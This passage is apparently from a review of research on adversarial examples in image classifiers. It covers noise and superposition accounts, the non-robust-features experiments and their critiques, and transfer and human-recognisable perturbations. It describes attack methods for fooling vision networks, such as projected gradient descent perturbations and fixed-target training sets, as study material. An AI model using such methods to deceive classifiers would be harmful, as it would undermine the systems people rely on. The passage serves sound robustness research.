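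Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to real image networks. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image and measured the share μ of noisy versions that a network got wrong. If the network's boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. A noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, typically lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. The noise is conspicuous, but it rarely causes an error because so little of it points towards the boundary.

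For most test images, several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks had adversarial examples at about the distance this formula predicts. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest image with that label was 0.246, and projected gradient descent found one at 0.189. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as we should expect from how networks perform in noise.

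At least one network, the robust MNIST network from 2017, is an exception, because it withstands small perturbations but does no better in random noise. The account also doesn't explain why networks make so many errors in noise. Training on noisy images only partly helps. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15 got 99.9% of the training images right, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

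### Features that share neurons

The newest of these accounts applies the sum from the linear account to features inside the network instead of pixels. A layer with d units can represent d features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to all the others. If it represents more than d features, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. But suppose that 100 features each overlap with "ship" by 0.05 and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.1. The activity for "ship" then rises by 0.5, though no sign of a ship has been added.

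Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small linear networks where they could control how much the features overlapped. Each network had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. When a network had as many hidden units as classes, the features did not need to overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. This supports Tanay and Griffin's view that linearity alone is not enough to make a network vulnerable.

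Attacks succeeded when there were fewer units than classes. The perturbations closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on the overlaps. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the inputs led the networks to the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

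The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and examined how attacks affected classes other than the original and the new label. When they compressed the input to the last layer into two numbers, overlaps between the classes predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the last layer cannot be the main explanation for those attacks, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

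In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into features, to estimate how many features were active. Attacking the images with projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether it makes that network vulnerable. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for such attacks does not by itself establish that superposition is their source.

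All these accounts explain how a small change can have a large effect, but they offer less explanation of why training makes a network sensitive to particular directions. On a rival account, those directions contain patterns that predict the label.

### Whether the same geometry applies to brains

The arguments from concentration and noise assume almost nothing about how a classifier works, so they could apply to a person. Ford and colleagues use a theorem that doesn't require a flat boundary. It shows that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. If a person mislabeled only one in a million noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, that distance would be 0.48, or roughly two of the 255 steps per pixel value when spread evenly. For a classifier that errs 10,000 times as often, the distance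 is 0.23, so even very high accuracy would give the person little protection.

The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and a far lower rate would allow a larger distance. The theorem also concerns pictures that are already noisy, and it assumes that an observer always gives the same answer to the same picture, which people may not do.

The other accounts depend on how the brain works. The linear account would apply if its neurons add up many inputs roughly in proportion, and the superposition account if they share features. Tanay and Griffin thought that human adversarial examples might be possible in theory but too improbable to turn up in practice. They suggested telling anyone worried about them, "Go ahead, generate them!" That is hard to do without access to a brain's connections, so people's failure to stumble on such images is weak evidence that none exist. If the cause is geometric,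 having adversarial examples may not distinguish networks from people, but the size and direction of the perturbations might.

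## Non-robust features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the directions to which a network is most sensitive carry information about the label. Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the label, and a network that uses them labels more photographs correctly. An adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another. If this is right, a network that switches from "dog" to "cat" is responding to real evidence for "cat" that people don't notice.

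Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does nothing to stop a network from using such evidence. It does not favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts the label "dog" equally well.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y of an image x is either 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree in sign with the label:

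average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker has changed every image in the most harmful way the budget allows:

average of [ the minimum of y·f(x + r) over all r within the budget ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A *useful non-robust feature* passes the first test with ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second even when γ is 0. It helps predict the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

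In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Standard training sets the weights only by how well each feature predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features, because the perturbations it computes at each step make those features point to the wrong label.

### A worked example with two features

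Suppose each image has only two values, x₁ and x₂. In one class they average 1 and 0.1, and in the other −1 and −0.1. Within each class they vary independently and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The two averages of x₂ are close together, but x₂ varies so little within each class that it separates the classes better than x₁ does. Guessing the class from the sign of x₁ alone is right 84% of the time, compared with 97.7% for x₂.

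For data like these, the best classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for x₂, so the score is x₁ + 40x₂. In the first class, the score has an average of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 40² × 0.05² = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. The boundary at 0 is therefore 2.24 standard deviations below the average, and the classifier is right about 98.7% of the time.

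Suppose an attacker shifts x₂ by 0.2 towards the other class. The average score falls from 5 to −3, and accuracy drops to about 9%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is still right 84% of the time.

After scaling, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.71 and x₂ of 0.89. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that an attack lowers a linear feature's usefulness by the budget times a fixed measure of the feature's sensitivity. With a budget of 0.2, robust usefulness is 0.57 for x₁ and −0.89 for x₂. By the definitions, then, x₂ is the more useful feature and also the non-robust one. In Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary, by contrast, the second pixel carried no information.

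Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this type in general and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget is set in the L2 norm, where a shift of 0.2 is the same size in x₁ as in x₂. The best classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, so the same shift is 0.2 standard deviations in x₁ but 4 in x₂. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

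They also worked out that with adversarial training, the classifier here still learns the correct averages but overestimates the variances, proportionally most where the true variance is small. For a budget that averages 0.2, their formula gives a variance of about 0.06 for x₂, up from 0.0025, and 1.09 for x₁, up from 1. The weight on x₂ falls from 40 to about 1.8, while the weight on x₁ stays at about 1.

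| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 84% | 84% |
| x₂ alone | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| x₁ + 40x₂ (best on ordinary data) | 98.7% | 9% |
| x₁ + 1.8x₂ (adversarial training) | 88% | 79% |

The robust classifier is almost 11 points less accurate on ordinary data because it ignores most of the evidence in x₂. This would explain why robust image networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs. But a classifier can sometimes be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe another arrangement of two classes in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training produces one that is accurate but not robust.

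Conclusions from simple data do not always carry over to images. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data, but this does not hold for CIFAR-10 images. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on experiments with real images.

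### Filtering the training images

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used a robust network as a filter. The activity of its second-to-last layer, written g(x), contains everything that the final decision draws on. For each training image x, they took a different training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1000 steps of gradient descent to

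minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x_r is the adjusted image. They then gave x_r the label of x. The new image has the features that the robust network uses in x. Its other features come from the random starting image, whose class has nothing to do with the label, so they are no help in learning it.

They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary test images. The budgets in the table are L2 norms. A budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by slightly more than 1 on the 0–255 scale.

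| Training | Ordinary images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on images filtered through a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images saw no adversarial examples during training, yet it classified almost half of the images correctly under the weaker attack. The results were similar when Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, and attacks of up to 2,500 steps barely lowered accuracy. So the same architecture and training procedure can produce a fragile network or a moderately robust one, depending on the training images.

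The last row is a control that used a standard network as the filter. The images it produced mostly resemble the random starting images, so their labels would look wrong to a person. A new network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly, though it had no resistance to attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later cited this result in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, as evidence that a network may not need any information that people find meaningful to do well on a standard set of images.

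Training on robustified images gives a network much less robustness than adversarial training does. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They suspected that non-robust features had come back during training, so they used the new network as a filter. The resulting images looked much more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one. Filtering the images therefore influences which features a network learns but doesn't determine them.

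### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment is a more direct test of whether perturbations contain useful patterns. For CIFAR-10 it goes as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose a target label for it.
2. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make a standard network give the image the target label.
3. Put the altered image into a new training set under the target label.
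4. Train a new network on this set from random weights, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

A picture of a ship with an invisible perturbation towards "truck" is labelled "truck" in the set. To a person, this picture and nearly every other one in the set look mislabelled. If the perturbation exploited only a quirk of the first network, the new network could learn nothing from it about real trucks and should score near the chance level of 10%.

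Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the set, one with each target chosen at random and one in which the target was always the next class in the list, so every ship became a truck. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
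|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the ten classes are equally common. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time if the test images were spread evenly over the original classes. This matters less with fixed targets, because the dog pictures are given another label and training therefore doesn't favour the answer "dog".

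Networks with a different architecture from the first one also learned from such sets, so the images do not merely encode the first network's weights. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images, the networks scored 55% after training with random targets and 44% after training with fixed targets.

Crawford and colleagues obtained similar results on CIFAR-10 in 2026, with 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets. The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five collections, and the new networks scored well above chance on all of them. The networks reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

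### Why fixed targets make a stricter test

When the target labels are chosen at random, a network might still learn from faint traces of the features that people use. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. Half of the pictures labelled "cat" are then cats, which the attack moves to 1.1, and half are dogs, which it moves to −0.9. The feature averages 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". The average is still higher for "cat", as it is in unaltered pictures, so a network could learn the robust feature from this small difference.

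With fixed targets, this cannot happen. Every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, with a value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, with a value of 0.9. A network that learned the visible feature would therefore get ordinary pictures wrong. Only the non-robust features, which the attack has reversed, lead to the correct answer.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the traces by training a classifier on only ten robust linear features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training with random targets, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features, and more complex robust features could account for a larger part. With fixed targets it scored 6.81%, below chance. The 43.7% obtained with fixed targets is therefore better evidence that non-robust features predict the label, even though it is lower than the 63.3%.

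After training on the fixed-target set, the two kinds of feature also give conflicting answers on ordinary images. A network that relies on what the picture visibly shows will call an ordinary ship a truck, while one that relies on the faint patterns will call it a ship. Ilyas and colleagues counted both answers on the ordinary test images, and repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust network, which should contain few non-robust features.

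| Perturbations computed on | Answers with the correct label | Answers with the next label in the list |
|---|---|---|
| A standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| A robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network followed the faint patterns far more often than the visible ones when trained with perturbations from a standard network, but it learned the visible rule when trained without them. In ordinary training, both kinds of feature agree with the label, so a network does not have to choose between them. Still, the comparison shows that the faint patterns are strong enough to compete with the visible ones.

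Goh pointed out that, under the definitions, a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one counts as a useful non-robust feature. In Tanay and Griffin's score x₁ + 100x₂, for example, all of the usefulness comes from x₁ and all of the fragility from x₂. The fixed-target result shows that at least some fragile patterns are predictive in themselves. If networks relied only on mixtures, the attack would reverse just the useless part. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label in the new training set, and the new network would fail on ordinary images, which it did not. Goh regards finding a definition that separates mixtures from fragile features that are themselves predictive as an open problem.

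These findings don't show that every adversarial perturbation works through useful features, and Engstrom and colleagues explicitly disclaim this. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the features are outside ordinary classification.

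### How much the features help on ordinary images

Mouton and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on medical images. On unaltered images the standard network scored higher, with 88.55% against 76.08% on tissue slides and 82.90% against 72.60% on retinal scans. When they blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better. On the slides, it scored 45.78% and the standard network 24.89%. Non-robust features seem to be reliable mainly on images that closely resemble the training images.

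Non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs, according to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Both networks were right on 66.1% and both were wrong on 19.6%. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% and the robust one alone on 4.3%, so the standard network's advantage of about 6 points combines a gain on some photographs with a smaller loss on others.

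Zhang and colleagues then removed the finest detail from the photographs. The standard network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had labelled correctly. A milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on those that only the robust network had labelled correctly. They take this as a sign that fine detail had helped the standard network in the first group and misled it in the second. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they had sorted the photographs by whether each network labelled them correctly, so any change to the pictures could only lower a score of 100% and raise a score of 0%. Two standard networks would also disagree on some photographs.

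In another test, they combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse content of a different one, and the wrong label carried over only 0.17% of the time. This suggests that whatever misleads the network in such photographs depends on how the fine detail fits the rest of the picture.

### Shared features as an explanation of transfer

If non-robust features are patterns in the data, two networks trained on similar photographs should both learn them. A perturbation that reverses these features for one network will then often cause errors in the other. This would explain why, in the 2013 experiments, enlarged perturbations made for one network also caused errors in another trained on none of the same images.

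Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five architectures. They used a ResNet-50 to compute a fixed-target training set, trained a network of each architecture on it, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images to estimate how readily that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 misled a standard network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the altered images were also misled more often by the adversarial examples. Five architectures are little evidence for a correlation, but it also held for targeted attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations fit the same trend.

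Feature similarity also matters in small artificial networks. In the toy experiments on superposition, transfer rose with the correlation between the inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports 33% transfer for an intermediate case, where the inputs were correlated in pairs.

Newer results complicate the explanation that perturbations transfer because networks share non-robust features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared networks of several designs under ordinary projected gradient descent. Perturbations transferred well between robust networks but poorly between standard ones, whose sensitive directions had almost nothing in common. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer especially well, and attributed this to the perturbations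 changing meaningful parts of the object that many networks use. Shared features could still explain transfer, but the features that people recognise may be more widely shared among networks than the non-robust ones.

Whether a perturbation affects other networks also depends on its size. Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard network and tested the resulting images on four copies trained from different random weights. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful perturbations hardly affected the copies' combined output. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. The smallest perturbations that work are thus often specific to one network, and the attack relies more on shared features as the budget grows.

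### What the account implies about likeness to people

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, standard networks and people differ in the features they use, not just in the answers they give. When a network calls an altered image of a ship a truck, it is responding to features that distinguish ships from trucks in photographs but that people don't use.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Their accompanying blog post, also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, illustrates this with a story about aliens who have only ever seen tiny images in ten arbitrary categories. To them, a faint pattern that indicates a "4" is as much a part of the picture as a pen stroke is to us. When they see a "2" with that pattern added, they cannot understand why humans insist that it is still a "2".

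The claim that people rely only on robust features is an assumption in this work, since Ilyas and colleagues did not test any people. The blog post bases the claim on the budget, which researchers choose so that the permitted changes do not affect human answers. A pattern too faint to change someone's answer might still influence it slightly.

The difference need not come from the architecture, because training the same architecture on robustified images, or training it adversarially, can give it different features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want a network to use the features humans use will have to build human preferences into its training. Explaining the network's decisions afterwards is not enough, because an explanation that mentions only features people recognise would omit part of the evidence the network used.

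Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small, highly predictive parts of the features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation could change the network's response to the whiskers while leaving the rest of the cat intact. In that case, people and networks would use much the same evidence, but the network would let a small part of it outweigh the rest.

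## Whether adversarial perturbations are features or bugs

The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper contrasts features with bugs. A bug here is a quirk of one trained network, which reacts strongly to a pattern that doesn't help predict what new images show. If adversarial perturbations exploited only bugs, better training might remove the weakness, and the perturbations would reveal little about how networks recognise ordinary photographs. If they exploit features, which do help with new images, a network can be vulnerable because it has learned its task well.

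In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the commenters Goh and Nakkiran began as sceptics, and each independently reproduced the experiment in which a network learns from images that look mislabelled. No attempt at replication failed, and the dispute was over what the result means.

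### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran suspected that projected gradient descent adds features of the target class almost by accident. Photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds, so an attack that pushes a dog towards "plane" probably makes the picture slightly bluer. To keep such patterns out, he attacked one ResNet-18, f, with the help of ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random weights. Each step of his attack lowers

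loss(f, x + r, target label) + average of loss(fᵢ, x + r, correct label).

If a pattern raises the "plane" score in all eleven networks, it lowers the first term but increases the second, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

He then measured how often a newly trained network that was not used in the attack also gave the altered images the target label. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every training picture is perturbed towards the next class in the list and given that class's label. The last two columns show how the resulting network labelled ordinary test images.

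| Attack | Success on f | Success on a new network | After training: correct label | After training: next label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target network about as reliably as the usual ones, yet a network trained on them learns almost nothing that helps it classify real images correctly. Its accuracy on real images is 2.5%, far below the 10% expected by chance, because it has learned the visible rule instead and labels an ordinary ship a truck. So some adversarial examples are bugs, and an attacker who looks for them can find many.

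Engstrom and colleagues accepted this in their reply, and the final version of the paper cites Nakkiran's construction in a footnote. Their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, because fixing every bug would then still leave the network vulnerable.

They did dispute that the usual attack leaks only a small amount of useful features. They argued that a network trained on the altered images would then mostly follow the visible rule, whereas theirs had mostly followed the faint patterns. Nakkiran's replication only partly supports this argument. The faint patterns came out slightly ahead with L2 perturbations, but the visible rule won by 40.4% to 23.7% with L∞ perturbations. Still, 23.7% is more than twice chance, even though the visible content of the training set points to the wrong answer. That is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry information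 about the classes.

Nakkiran also drew a consequence that makes the features look stronger. If every training picture keeps its correct label but receives an invisible perturbation towards the next class, a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with it. Yet by the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on it should associate each class's faint patterns with the previous label in the list. From the original result of 43.7%, he inferred that the network would give ordinary images this shifted label 43.7% of the time, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer.

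### The black and white squares

Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran's example is a set of CIFAR-10-sized images, each entirely black or entirely white. Black pixels have a value of −1 and white pixels a value of 1, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel, and 10% of the images are mislabeled. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel value is above zero would tell black from white even if an attacker changed every pixel by almost 0.9.

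Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every new square. When he stopped after one pass through the training images, the network was robust.

About 1,000 of the training squares have the wrong label. A white square labelled "black" differs from the other white squares only in its pixel noise, so the network can fit that label only if its output changes sharply with tiny differences in noise. This brings its decision boundary close to nearly every square. The effect requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. Fitting correct labels would not require such sensitivity, and without pixel noise all white squares would be identical, so no network could give them different labels.

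Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as a practical demonstration of something theory had already suggested. But overfitting of this kind cannot explain their own result, because a network that had memorised the chance details of one training set would pass on nothing that helps with new photographs.

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". For any robust feature, one can write down a fragile one, like Tanay and Griffin's score x₁ + 100x₂, that takes the same value on every real image and differs only elsewhere. Under the definition, every set of images, including the squares, therefore has useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition does not quite capture what they have in mind, and base their argument on the experiments.

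### How common each kind is

If both kinds exist, it matters which kind an ordinary attack finds. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart, again using four retrained copies of the attacked network. They measure how far the copies' average output moves between the original image and the altered one, and divide by how far it typically moves between two ordinary images of the classes concerned. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the copies' output, so it exploits a bug of the attacked network. A score of 1 means that it changed their output as much as switching to an image of a different class typically would.

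The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. It covers standard training, adversarial training, and sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights instead of its input.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
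| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For a standard network, bugs dominate only at a perturbation size of 1/255, where attacks often fail and the network still labelled 66.5% of images correctly. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, there are almost no bugs. Crawford and colleagues suggest that smaller perturbations are enough to exploit bugs, but that gradients lead mainly towards features because features shaped the network throughout its training.

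Two further findings suggest that the score reflects a real difference. When adversarial images were shifted, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured, as the network's training images had been, those from the usual attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network went back to the original label. Sharpness-aware training also reduced the bugs without making the features more robust. The average perturbation needed to change the features was 0.013 per pixel, the same as after standard training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

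The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. If one network learned a predictive pattern that its copies missed, the method would classify an attack on that pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some designs and data, and think adversarial examples probably lie on a continuum between features and bugs. The steep fall as the budget grows is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

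### Learning from another network's mistakes

Two of the comments offered other explanations of how a network can learn from images that look mislabelled. Goh's explanation was the leakage of robust features. This does not account for the fixed-target result, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to address concerns about leakage.

Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images without the perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, after which it labelled 63.1% of test images correctly. He then had it label the 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels and the pixels unaltered. A new network trained on only these images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

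In a stranger version, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". Wallace trained a new network on the clothes with these labels, and it classified 91.0% of real digits correctly, although its training had included no pictures of digits. He regards all such results, including the original experiment, as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The wrong labels come from a trained network and so carry information about it.

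Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can have a different architecture from the old one, so it must be copying features, as they had claimed, rather than weights. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues added that labels from a trained network are not enough, since Nakkiran's altered images also carry the label the attacked network gives them, but a network trained on them learns nothing useful.

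The reply seems right but limited, because anyone can see a green background. Wallace's experiment shows that features can be learned from mistakes, but not whether people could notice those features. Only the fixed-target experiment is relevant to that question, because the visible content of its images is misleading.

### Whether the features help with anything but labels

The word "feature" suggests something that belongs to the picture and is worth noticing for many purposes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues tested this with three training methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

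They trained each kind of network on robustified images, to test robust features, and on images linked to their labels only by a standard network's features, to test non-robust ones. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features, tested it on ordinary images, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with labelled training but 0.14 with the diffusion model.

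Non-robust patterns computed on a contrastive network are also specialised. When Li and colleagues computed such patterns and trained new networks on them, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%, and the other two kinds reached 10.1% and 13.7%, where chance is 10%. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways.

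Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like a secret trigger pattern planted in the training images. Their test demands more than the original claim, which was only that these features predict the label. The test may also be somewhat unfair, because the altered images differ from ordinary photographs by an L2 change of only 0.5, and learning to fill in missing patches does little to make a network sensitive to such a faint change. A low score may therefore mean that the network doesn't use the pattern, not that the pattern is uninformative. That would still imply that a network's sensitivity to these patterns comes more from the task it was trained on than from its architecture or the photographs alone.

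### Whether the features are incomprehensible to people

The 2019 claim by Ilyas and colleagues partly holds up. Ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that predict their labels, and the usual attacks on standard networks, at the usual perturbation sizes, work largely by changing these patterns. But the abstract also calls these features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and later work gives reason to doubt that brittleness makes them incomprehensible.

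One reason is that fragile features may be parts of familiar ones, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* by combining the two methods of the 2019 paper. They trained a network on fixed-target images, which should leave it with only non-robust features, and tested it on images filtered through robust networks, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the network should have scored below chance, because its training had linked visible content to the wrong labels.

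It scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. The CIFAR-10 effect is small, and the filter may have let some unrelated fragile patterns through. The ImageNet scores are better evidence that at least some fragile features belong to the same parts of the picture that people use.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, for which they looked for recognisable shapes in perturbations. A perturbation computed on one network looks like static, but they supposed that each network adds its own noise and captures only part of the relevant shape, so averaging over many networks would cancel the noise and assemble the parts. For each of 200 photographs, they attacked 270 networks, using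 ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations.

The outlines of objects appeared in the averaged perturbations. A photograph of a shark gave a shark-shaped pattern with light and dark reversed, which lowers the contrast of the real shark when added to the picture. Menn and colleagues amplified the patterns and asked people to choose among 20 classes, with twelve people judging each quarter of the set. Excluding the best and worst score in each group, people named the original object 80.7% of the time, where chance is 5%. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from single networks. VGG-16, a network not used in the averaging, identified 5.5% of those and 56.0% of the averaged ones.

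The recognisable region of the perturbation also lowers accuracy more than the rest does. Perturbing only the pixels inside the object's outline lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background, which covers a somewhat larger area, left accuracy between 60.6% and 69.0%.

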